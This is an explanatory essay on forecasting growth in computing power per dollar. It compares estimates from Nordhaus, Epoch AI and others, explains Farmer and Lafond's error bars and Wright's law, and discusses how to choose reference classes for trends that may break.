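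The trends that Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs run to 2025, and readers can easily confuse two sets of figures in that study. The doubling times in its abstract, 1.43 years at 16 bits and 1.67 years at 32 bits, are for speed per chip and take no account of price. Launch prices rose 14.8 percent a year over the same period, so a chip that was 62.3 percent faster each year gave only

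1.623 / 1.148 = 1.41

times as much speed per dollar, hence the slower doubling time of two years.

Speed and speed per dollar can grow at different rates. For the best chip of each year, both 16-bit speed and price rose faster than average. Speed grew 68.7 percent a year, but speed per dollar grew only about 38 percent a year.

### Epoch AI's sales-weighted series

A list of models gives a chip that sold a few thousand units the same weight as one that sold millions. Epoch AI avoided this in its series for 2023 to 2025 by weighting each chip by its sales. For every quarter it calculated

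performance per dollar = Σ(performance of chip i × units sold) ÷ Σ(price of chip i × units sold),

where the sums run over 24 types of chip. The result is the computing power that the average dollar bought. Performance is again peak speed times the number of bits, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives the headline growth rate of 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Very little of this growth was gradual. The average barely rose until mid-2024, while most spending went to the H100 and the similar H200. Nvidia's Blackwell chips then made up about 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. The GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the data, gives about 1.7 times as much computing per dollar as an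 H100 at its 2025 price, and the later GB300 gives 2.3 times as much.

The 49 percent therefore mostly measures one change of product generation. Epoch AI found the interval by repeatedly resampling the data, but data with only one such change can't show how much the gain varies from one generation to the next. A longer comparison gives some reassurance. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 was at its launch in 2016. That is 5.2 doublings in about nine years, or one every 1.7 years, although two chips are weak evidence of a trend.

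Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so its data misses later discounts. For in-house chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, it uses the price the designer pays manufacturing partners, which leaves out the margin that cloud customers pay. The effect on the average is small so far. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, and removing them lowers that quarter's figure by about 6 percent. The lower figure still includes other TPUs, because Epoch AI's published table doesn't separate them from the rest of a combined category. If in-house chips took a much larger share of spending, the average would jump even if no outside buyer could get a better deal.

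### Why the figures differ

Here are the main estimates together.

| Series | Measure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | computing power per $1,000 | 1900–1940 | 4 years |
| Moravec | computing power per $1,000 | 1940–1980 | 2 years |
| Nordhaus | computations per dollar of cost | 1945–1980 | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | computations per dollar of cost | 1980–2006 | 1.1 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS per dollar | 1940s to about 2002 | 1.7 years |
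| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s per dollar | 1940s to about 2002 | 2.3 years |
| Koh and Magee, extended by Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS per dollar | 1940–2014 | 1.6 years |
| AI Impacts | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, cheapest hardware | 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPU benchmark performance, without price | 2000–2023 | about 3.5 years |
| Epoch AI (2022) | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, all GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years |
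| Epoch AI (2022) | the same, machine-learning GPUs | 2006–2021 | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI (2022) | the same, best value each month | 2006–2021 | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit speed per chip, without price | 2007–2025 | 1.43 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit speed per chip, without price | 2007–2025 | 1.67 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2007–2025 | 2.0 years |
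| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 2007–2025 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI (2026) | bit-weighted performance per dollar spent | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years |

Much of the spread among the recent series comes from the choice of chips. The cheapest hardware at each date improved more slowly than GPUs as a whole. AI Impacts' figure of 3.0 to 4.8 years is for the cheapest hardware, so it is fairer to compare it with Epoch AI's 2.95 years for the best value each month than with the 2.46 years for all GPUs. The second comparison suggests a larger recovery after 2017 than the data support.

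Estimates also depend on the number format and on how a study treats tensor cores, Nvidia's name for specialised circuits that multiply tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor cores whenever a chip has them. Two earlier Epoch AI studies, from 2023 and 2024, tracked them separately and found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 30 percent a year, compared with 41 percent for Del Sozzo and colleagues. The two groups' 32-bit growth rates agree to within about one percentage point.

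Some disagreements between studies shrink once their figures are in the same units. Baily and colleagues, in work that Del Sozzo and colleagues discuss, reported that the price of a unit of GPU speed fell about 24 percent a year. If that is an ordinary yearly rate, a dollar bought 32 percent more speed each year (1 / 0.76 = 1.32), almost the same as the 31 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found at 32 bits. The two studies differ much more about where the gain came from. Baily and colleagues, who included desktop and laptop GPUs, found modest growth in speed at nearly constant prices. In data centres, speed grew much faster, but rising prices offset part of the gain.

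Prices are the least reliable part of the record. Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top data-centre chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their 102 GPUs from the per-dollar trends because they had no official price for them. Adjusting for inflation of 2.5 percent a year would raise their estimate from 41 percent to about 44 percent, closer to Epoch AI's 49 percent.

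Measuring over short periods also makes estimates disagree. In mid-2024, an analyst using Epoch AI's sales data would have found growth of 6 percent a year, or a doubling time of twelve years. Eighteen months later, the same method gave a doubling time of 1.7 years.

### How splicing makes a curve look smooth

Most of the long series join one benchmark to another by chaining. If index A ends in year s and index B takes over, the chained index in a later year t is

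I(t) = A(s) × B(t) / B(s).

Benchmark B starts where A stopped, so the joined curve can't jump at s, even if real performance did. After s, the slope depends entirely on B, and two reasonable benchmarks can give different slopes. Nordhaus compared two sets of office programs on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months. Performance per dollar rose at 38 percent a year on one set and 24 percent on the other, and he could not find out why. If such a gap lasted ten years, the two estimates would differ by a factor of four.

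Nordhaus also tested his chained index. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. Using those results, Moravec's formula gave a speed of 4.7 × 10¹¹ times that of manual calculation, compared with 4.1 × 10¹¹ in the chained index. This is good evidence that the joins did not add up to a large error over the whole record, at least for simple arithmetic. It provides little evidence about the index's accuracy in the years in between, because errors in different decades can cancel out.

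The choice of machines can distort the measured trend more than the choice of benchmarks. Suppose an old kind of computer gives 64 units of computing per dollar and has stopped improving, while a new kind gives one unit per dollar and doubles every year. The old kind remains the better buy for six years. A researcher who records the old kind in year 0 and the new kind in year 8, when it gives 256 units, will find a fourfold improvement over eight years, or a doubling every four years. Neither kind improved at that rate, and a buyer who always chose the better one would have seen no progress for six years, then a doubling in each of the next two.

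Something similar can happen whenever a record moves between classes of machine. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Two years of progress at Nordhaus's rate would account for a factor of 3.4. The remaining factor of ten is the difference between a supercomputer and a personal computer, but a curve that moved from one to the other would show it as growth. Nordhaus's sample seems to have shifted in this way. His median machine of the 1980s was only twice as powerful as that of the 1970s and had half the memory, yet its computing cost about a twelfth as much per unit, probably because many small, cheap computers had entered the data.

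Even a series for a single type of chip combines different measurements. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier models. The new circuits and the tensor cores that followed in 2017 raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. This increase accounts for roughly a quarter of all the doublings between 2007 and 2025, and it came from a design change that Nvidia can't repeat in the same form.

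A single wrong price at the end of a series can also distort the trend. AI Impacts examined a Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware capable of a billion FLOP/s, in which the price fell by 5.7 powers of ten in the 18 years from 1997. The last entry was more than ten times cheaper than any price AI Impacts could find, and it could not confirm the entry in half an hour of checking. If that entry is too low by a factor of ten, computing per dollar doubled every 1.15 years over that period instead of every 0.95. Epoch AI faced a similar problem in 2022 and dropped all GPUs from before 2006, partly because it could not trace the sources for their speeds.

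Nordhaus's chart of computing costs uses a logarithmic scale covering fifteen powers of ten, so a machine that cost ten times more than the trend for its date sits only one fifteenth of the chart's height away from the trend line. At his average rate of decline, costs took five years to fall by that much. Errors and plateaus of that size are hard to see on a chart spanning a century and a half, but they would ruin a ten-year forecast.

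### One exponential or several

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* argues that computing hardware has improved faster than exponentially when measured over a long enough period. Nordhaus's figures partly fit this, with almost no trend before 1945, fast growth after it and still faster growth after 1985. But if growth had kept accelerating smoothly, doubling times would have kept getting shorter. In the table above, no series that begins after 2005 shows computing per dollar doubling in less than 1.7 years, while Nordhaus's figure for 1985 to 1995 is 0.9 years. Much of the long-run acceleration also comes from the contrast with the pre-war decades, for which the data are worst.

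A single exponential fits the record no better. Nordhaus's data are inconsistent with a constant rate of improvement since 1945, and CPU progress slowed sometime between 2005 and 2015. The record looks like a series of exponentials with different growth rates, each lasting a decade or two.

Whether GPUs have since brought a recovery depends on the buyer. For AI developers using 16 bits or fewer, computing per dollar has doubled about every two years or slightly faster, much faster than for the cheapest hardware from 2011 to 2017. For programs that need 32 bits, Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of about two and a half years up to 2021, and Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate about the same up to 2025, so there is no sign of acceleration. Progress for both kinds of buyer has been much slower than in the 1990s.

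## Extrapolating the trend and its uncertainty

If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 2.3 years, it will grow 20-fold in ten years. A planner also needs to know how surprising a 10-fold or 50-fold gain would be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives error bars for such forecasts and tests them on the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer.

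### A random walk with drift

The traditional method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage has pushed this year's cost 20 percent above the line, the forecast for next year drops straight back to it. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that each year's cost starts from wherever the previous year's cost ended up:

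log cost this year = log cost last year − g + shock.

Here g is the drift, the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost, which equals the continuous growth rate of computing power per dollar. The shock is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s (roughly, its typical size). Its effect is permanent because each year's cost starts from the previous year's. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

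The forecaster estimates g by averaging the last m yearly changes. Adding up the changes cancels every cost except the first and the last, so the estimate is the total fall in log cost over m years, divided by m. This gives the latest cost a lot of influence. If m is 15 and the latest cost is too low by a factor of two, the cost forecast starts too low and falls too steeply, so it overstates computing power per dollar ten years ahead by a factor of 3.2.

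If the shocks are independent of one another, the error in the forecast of log cost t years ahead has a variance of

s² × (t + t²/m).

The t in the bracket comes from future shocks. Each year adds one shock with variance s², so after t years the shocks have a total variance of s²t. The t²/m comes from not knowing the true drift. The estimated drift is an average of m past changes, so its variance is s²/m. The same estimation error is added to the forecast every year, so after t years the error is t times as large and its variance is t² times as large. Collecting more past data reduces this part of the variance but not the part from future shocks. The two parts are equal when t = m, which is when the forecast covers as many years as the past data.

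The forecaster also has to estimate s from the same m changes, and a short record can easily make a technology look steadier than it is. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives large errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does. A 95 percent interval then extends 2.14 standard errors to each side of the forecast with 15 past changes and 2.78 with five, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution.

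Suppose that g is 0.30 a year, s is 0.15 and m is 15. These values are assumed, but a drift of 0.30 means a doubling every 2.3 years, close to the recent record for GPUs. Over ten years the median gain is e³, or 20-fold. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/15) = 0.375, so the standard error is 0.61 and the interval extends 1.31 to each side of 3 on the logarithmic scale, or from 5.4-fold to 75-fold. Over five years the median gain is 4.5-fold and the interval is 2.0-fold to 10-fold. Over fifteen years the median gain is 90-fold and the interval is 15-fold to 524-fold.

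### Testing the error bars

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only earlier data and comparing the forecast with what followed. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on six years of data (m = 5) and looking up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility at that date so they could pool errors from technologies as different as memory chips and milk.

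The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good years tended to follow good years, and bad years bad ones. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond modelled it by letting each year's shock carry over into the next year at θ times its size. The variance becomes

s² × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (t + t²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²).

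When the record and the horizon are both long, this is close to the old variance multiplied by (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²). The multiplier exceeds one because shocks that arrive in runs take longer to cancel out. Runs also distort the estimate of the drift, since a single run of favorable shocks can dominate a short record.

Averaging the values of θ measured on individual technologies gives 0.25, while choosing the value that reproduces the size of the hindcasting errors gives 0.63. Farmer and Lafond used simulated data sets to test both values, because overlapping forecasts for the same technology are not independent evidence. The pooled errors were compatible with 0.63 but not with 0.25. The higher value is therefore better for error bars, although it probably makes up for other faults in the model besides autocorrelation, such as growth rates that change over time.

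Here is the same example with each value of θ.

| Years ahead | Median gain | 95% interval, independent shocks | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 times | 2.0 to 10 | 1.7 to 12 | 1.5 to 13 |
| 10 | 20 times | 5.4 to 75 | 4.2 to 96 | 3.5 to 116 |
| 15 | 90 times | 15 to 524 | 11 to 737 | 8.4 to 965 |

Even these intervals may be too narrow, because 0.15 is a low volatility for something that improves so fast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies with a faster drift also had larger shocks. Their straight-line fit, s = 0.02 + 0.76g, gives about 0.25 for a drift of 0.30. The measured values of s were 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. With s at 0.25 and θ at 0.63, the ten-year interval runs from 1.1-fold to 375-fold. An interval that wide supports little more than the conclusion that computing will probably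 get cheaper. A forecaster should therefore measure s carefully and distrust a low value from a series in which splicing has removed the jumps.

The hindcasts were also easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, for showing no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster halfway through one of those records could not have known to exclude that technology. Even for the remaining 53, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead, and there were far fewer forecasts to judge by beyond that.

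### Wright's law

In a random walk with drift, costs fall simply because time passes. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, related the cost of a plane to the number already built. Wright's law states that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total made so far, doubles. If Q is cumulative production and a and w are constants,

cost = a × Q^(−w).

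Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated w at 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM, so each doubling cut the cost of transistors by 44 percent and of DRAM by 38 percent.

If cumulative production Q grows exponentially at a continuous rate r, then Q is proportional to e^(rt), and cost, which is proportional to Q^(−w), is proportional to e^(−wrt). This is an ordinary time trend with a drift of w × r. In the transistor data, w × r is 0.849 × 0.582 = 0.494, and the drift measured directly is 0.498. From such data alone, a forecaster can't tell whether transistors became cheaper because manufacturers made more of them or because engineering improved with time.

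Production rarely grows this smoothly, but cumulative production comes close, because a bad year barely changes a total built up over decades. For DRAM, the standard deviation of the yearly growth rate was 0.25 for production and 0.13 for cumulative production.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas on 62 technologies with between 10 and 39 years of data. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a plain time trend did almost as well. A formula based on each year's production, which attributes progress to economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's proposed equation, which combines time and cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

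Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using the random-walk version of each law. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction. The comparison also favoured Wright's law because its hindcasts used the actual production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would have to predict. For business-as-usual forecasts, the time trend is simpler and about as accurate.

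### When production speeds up

The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing at its old rate. Suppose cumulative production has been growing at a continuous rate of 0.40 a year and w is 0.75, which gives a drift of 0.30. Then demand surges, and cumulative production starts growing at 0.80 a year. A time trend still predicts a 20-fold gain in ten years. Wright's law now predicts a drift of 0.60 and a 403-fold gain, if production keeps growing at the new rate for the whole decade.

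Production of AI chips has sped up in this way. Epoch AI's figures show that quarterly purchases of computing power grew 40-fold from 2023 to 2025, but the cumulative total grew by less because it includes everything sold before 2023. If the cumulative total grew tenfold, Wright's law with the exponent for DRAM would predict that the cost of a unit of computing power fell by a factor of 4.8. A time trend with a drift of 0.30 would predict a factor of 2.3, much closer to the 2.5 that buyers saw.

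This doesn't refute Wright's law, which is about production costs. Buyers pay a price that includes Nvidia's margin, and a surge in demand gives a seller little reason to pass savings on. It's also unclear which chips should count as production experience. If manufacturers learn from all advanced chips, not only AI chips, the relevant cumulative production has grown much less than tenfold. A forecaster who expects the AI boom to speed up the fall in prices would need to settle which chips count and whether sellers will pass savings on.

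Better evidence on sudden accelerations comes from the Second World War, when the US government ordered weapons because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. Output rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative production did not grow at a steady rate over time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected cost changes for more than 500 military products and 152 monthly series on labour productivity. At Ford, output of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling. Across all the data, growing experience and the passage of time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs, although individual products varied widely.

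In the example above, an equal split gives a drift of 0.45 after the surge and a 90-fold gain in ten years, between the 20-fold gain from the time trend and the 403-fold gain from Wright's law. Armoured cars are a poor guide to chips, so the 90-fold figure only illustrates how much the forecast depends on the split.

### Curves that bend upward

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* tests four curves on six long series, including calculations per second and calculations per second per dollar. A simple exponential, which grows at a constant rate, fits worst, and the data reject it in all six cases. The other three are Ray Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially; a pair of exponentials that meet at a break; and a power function whose doubling time shortens by a constant amount each year until it reaches zero.

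At that point the power function gives infinite computing power. This is physically impossible, so if the function describes the past correctly, growth must change its form before then. The estimated dates for this singularity are too uncertain to be useful. The pair of exponentials had the best score in five of the six series after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to show which function is right.

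All these curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards. In a made-up example, one series doubles every two years forever, while another doubles every two years now, but its doubling time shortens by a tenth of a year each year. If the two are equal today, they differ by less than a factor of two throughout the past ten years, which is easy to miss in scattered data. They differ by a factor of four after ten more years and about 80 after fifteen, and the second series reaches infinity after twenty.

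A close fit over the past is therefore very weak evidence for a faster-than-exponential forecast, and the slowdown since the 1990s counts against one.

If the trend is a pair of exponentials, the forecaster must decide how much of the past to use. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, errors kept shrinking as m rose to 16, the longest window they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. This should happen if growth rates are constant, but Nordhaus's rates for computing change over time. By his figures, a forecaster in 1995 who looked back ten years would have found a drift of 0.743 and predicted a gain of about 1,700-fold over the next ten years. Looking back twenty years would have given a drift of 0.48 and a prediction of 121-fold. At the rate Nordhaus gives for the years after 1995, the gain was 437-fold.

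Choosing the window after inspecting the chart makes things worse, because almost any claim about the trend will fit some choice of segments. A forecaster who accepts that the trend has broken before, but extends the latest segment in a straight line, is assuming that it won't break again.

### Curves that level off

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. S-shaped curves are the most widely used growth curves in technology forecasting, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field. The commonest are the logistic and the Gompertz curve. If performance starts at 1, has a ceiling of C and grows at an initial rate close to k, the logistic curve is

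P(t) = C / (1 + (C − 1) × e^(−kt)).

While P is far below C, this is almost identical to an exponential. The table below uses k = 0.30 and compares a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting value, a ceiling at 100,000 times, and no ceiling.

| Years from start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 90 | 90 | 83 |
| 25 | 1,808 | 1,776 | 644 |
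| 40 | 162,755 | 61,942 | 994 |

After fifteen years, the curve with the lower ceiling, 1,000, is only 8 percent below the exponential, while a single year's shock in the earlier example is typically about 15 percent. Its growth rate has fallen only from 0.30 to 0.275, and with yearly shocks of 0.15, measuring a growth rate precisely enough to detect that difference would take more than a century. Yet 25 years later, the curves with the two ceilings differ by a factor of 62. A curve-fitting program will still report a best estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate will mostly reflect the noise in the last few points.

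Forecasters also commonly make the opposite mistake of treating a temporary plateau as the end of exponential growth. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) gives the example of optical alignment in chip-making, where performance seemed to flatten and then started improving again. The paper points out that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves that do not last. The plateau in Epoch AI's sales-weighted series before mid-2024 could have misled a forecaster in the same way.

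Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology levels off but argues that the overall trend continues. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes his position as being that each technology builds on those before it, so the succession of technologies determines the overall path. *The real cost of sequencing* likewise treats the long exponential trends in computing as the sum of many overlapping S-curves.

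This is a reasonable description of the past, but S-curves add up to a steady exponential only if new technologies keep arriving at regular intervals. If each one raises the ceiling tenfold and a new one arrives every 7.7 years, the average drift is 0.30. If the wait grows to twelve years, the drift falls to 0.19 and the doubling time lengthens from 2.3 to 3.6 years. Kurzweil's argument explains how growth can outlast any one technology, but neither it nor a curve fitted to past totals establishes that the next technology will be ready in time.

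### What the error bars leave out

The intervals cover random shocks and error in the estimated drift. They don't cover uncertainty about which data series to use, although choosing a different number format can halve a ten-year forecast. They also don't cover the possibility that the true drift changes over time.

Farmer and Lafond knew that some of their technologies had gone through trend breaks, which are lasting changes in the rate of improvement, but they did not model these explicitly. The breaks still added to the hindcasting errors, and fitting θ to those errors widened the error bars. Error bars with θ at 0.63 therefore partly account for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the 53 technologies, but not for kinds of break that the sample doesn't contain, such as a physical limit on the size of transistors.

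The model can therefore greatly overstate the chance that growth will continue. For solar modules, which have a drift of 0.10 and the same volatility of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that the price in 2030 would be above its 2013 level. For the computing example with θ at 0.63, the same method gives only about a one in 800 chance that a dollar will buy no more computing in ten years than it does now. This assumes that the underlying trend does not change. If a forecaster sees even a 5 percent chance of growth stopping altogether, the bottom of the 95 percent interval drops from a 3.5-fold gain to roughly no gain.

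A break in the trend can also speed growth up. Nordhaus's figures give a drift of 0.216 for 1975 to 1985, so a forecaster in 1985 would have predicted a ninefold gain over the next ten years. With s at 0.15 and θ at 0.63, the 95 percent interval would have run from 1.2-fold to 65-fold. At Nordhaus's rate for 1985 to 1995, the gain was about 1,700-fold. Raising s to 0.38, the value for DRAM, lifts the top of the interval only to about 1,400-fold, and the bottom becomes a 19-fold increase in the price of computing.

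## Choosing a reference class

Error bars around an extrapolated trend leave out most of the risk that the trend itself will change, and the curve can't show how large that risk is. A forecaster can estimate this risk from how often similar trends have changed, but first has to decide which trends are similar.

### The outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls leading a team in Israel in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, they had an outline and a couple of chapters. Each member privately estimated how long the rest would take, and the estimates centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from that point on. Fox said that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years; Kahneman's team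 took eight.

Kahneman calls the team's own estimates an inside view, because they rested on its plan and its progress so far. The outside view starts from the results of similar cases, then adjusts for what is special about the present one. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect past statistics, and that the inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic.

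The method works best with a large set of closely similar cases, which railway planners have. According to Collins, in *The outside view*, forecasts of rail demand are typically 51 percent too high, so the planners of the next line can lower their forecast to correct for that.

Kahneman's team extrapolated from its own record, and he counts this as the inside view. By that standard, extending a trend in computing may also be an inside view, even though it ignores what engineers are planning. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) complains that people now use “outside view” for trend extrapolation, loose analogies and intuition, which gives those methods a reputation that only reference-class forecasting has earned. A commenter on his post defends the wider meaning because most of these methods look for patterns without a causal model. The narrower meaning is more useful here because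 it separates fitting a curve, which gives the speed of growth, from using a reference class, which can give the chance that such growth will last.

Kahneman promises a useful answer only "if the reference class is properly chosen", and every case belongs to many classes. The growth of computing per dollar can be grouped with earlier periods in the history of computing, with other technologies that became cheaper, or with other exponential trends. These classes give different probabilities that the growth will continue for another fifteen years. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and many think it is a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency.

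In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the reference class problem affects anyone who wants probabilities to guide action. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to choose 70 percent over 90, and past frequencies support different figures depending on the reference class. Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional on some description of the case. The different figures then no longer contradict each other, but he concedes that the forecaster still has to know which description to use.

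According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025), statistical methods can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for a single case. A forecast of computing prices is a single case, because computing has only one price history. *Inside/Outside View* describes the usual deadlock, in which one person forecasts the effects of the Internet from those of agriculture, another forecasts them from those of television, and neither can give the other a reason to switch.

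*Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who trusts the outside view when the cases have similar causes and expects it to fail when the causes change. This test is sensible, but applying it requires knowing the causes, and the outside view was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

### Computing's own past

The most obvious reference class is earlier decades of the same record. In Nordhaus's figures, computing per dollar grew at a continuous rate of at least 21.6 percent a year in every decade from 1945 to 1995, which is at least an 8.7-fold gain (e^2.16) per decade. A forecaster in 1997 could conclude that growth was very likely to continue, at a continuous rate between 22 and 74 percent a year. But the five decades are not independent cases, because they all come from one industry, with many of the same firms and customers throughout.

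People also study this record because the growth lasted. Suppose 100 industries each start an exponential trend, and each trend has a 5 percent chance of ending every year. After 32 years, which is how old Moore's first article was in 1997, about 19 of the trends will still be running. Journalists will write about those 19 and forget the other 81. Each survivor has lasted 32 years, but its chance of lasting another 15 is 46 percent, the same as when it began. Moore's law is a survivor too, so a forecaster who uses it alone to judge how long trends last will overestimate their durability.

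### Technologies with falling costs

The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond used for their error bars form a broader class. Their trends were steady enough to forecast, which supports the view that falling costs tend to keep falling. But most of the costs fell slowly, with a median drift of about 0.07 a year, which halves a cost in ten years. Only transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing had a drift above 0.12. If computing improved at the median rate, a dollar would buy less than three times as much after fifteen years, compared with 90 times as much at a drift of 0.30. Computing is so unusual in this class that the other technologies are little help in predicting how fast its costs will fall, though they may still help in predicting whether the fall will continue.

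Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by what was available. Thirty-nine of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book. Those records stop just before the price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Most plastics come from oil, so the sample probably misses one of the shocks most likely to have broken its trends.

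The class also looks more uniform in hindsight than it did at the start. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar cells first powered a satellite in 1958. A forecaster in 1960 could reasonably have put both in the same class, as new ways to make electricity. Solar modules have since become about 2,330 times cheaper, while the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants rose two- or threefold. The inside view did no better for nuclear power, since experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The price of coal, a much older energy source, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no lasting trend.

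### Exponential trends that ended

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran at up to 740,000 clock cycles a second. Intel's fastest Pentium 4, in 2004, ran at 3.8 billion. Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years for 33 years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion cycles a second, less than twice the 2004 speed.

Airliners cruised at about 170 kilometres an hour in the mid-1920s and about 900 when the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958, a doubling roughly every thirteen years. Airliners today cruise at about the same speed as the 707. Extending the earlier trend gives 2,300 kilometres an hour for 1976. Concorde entered service that year at about 2,150, but only two airlines bought it and it stopped flying in 2003.

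The two trends ended for different reasons. Heat stopped the rise in clock speeds, while airliners stopped getting faster because faster flight cost more than most passengers would pay. In both cases, the earlier data showed little sign that the trend was about to end.

This class includes only trends that ended, so it has the opposite selection bias from Moore's law and can't give the chance that a trend will end within fifteen years. A fair estimate would require following every trend that had run for about thirty years at some date, whether or not it later ended.

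The end of rapid growth in clock speed around 2004 may not count against a forecast that computing will keep getting cheaper. Manufacturers used their extra transistors in other ways, so computing per dollar kept growing, though more slowly for ordinary processors. The same event can therefore go into one reference class as the end of a trend in clock speed, and into another as a change during which the broader trend in computing per dollar continued.

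### Changes of computing technology

Bostrom relied on the second interpretation. In 1998 and again in 2000, he pointed out that the trend had continued as computers moved from relays (switches worked by electromagnets) to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, integrated circuits and very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts many thousands of transistors or more on one chip. If growth continued through these four changes, it might also continue after silicon reached the limit he expected in about 2007.

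Nordhaus's figures allow a rough check, although his periods don't line up exactly with the changes in technology. Computer builders moved from relays to vacuum tubes in the mid-1940s, when growth jumped from 0.6 to 45 percent a year. The trend had barely begun before this change, so this isn't a case of the trend surviving one. In his 2000 article, Bostrom himself claimed steady doubling only for the previous half century, which leaves out relays.

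The next two changes fit his claim much better. Growth fell from 45 to 42 percent a year around the move to transistors in the late 1950s, and to 36 percent around the move to integrated circuits in the 1960s. VLSI arrived around 1980, in the slowest decade since the war, when growth was 22 percent a year. After 1985, the growth rate more than tripled. Computing kept getting cheaper throughout, but a forecaster who extended the previous decade's rate would have predicted too much growth for the first decade of VLSI and far too little for the second.

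VLSI is also a doubtful entry on the list, because it is the integrated circuit with more transistors, made by printing patterns on silicon in much the same way. Kurzweil's version of the argument also has five technologies, but it begins with electromechanical calculators and ends with the integrated circuit. Both men drew their boundaries after the fact, and a writer who knows that growth continued can always add another transition that the trend survived by splitting one stage in two.

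This leaves about two clear cases, and they are not fully independent, since many of the same firms and buyers took part in both. Engineers had also used transistors in hearing aids and radios, and integrated circuits in missiles, before most computer makers adopted them. The two cases support the claim that growth can continue when a working replacement already exists. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when engineers have only ideas for one.

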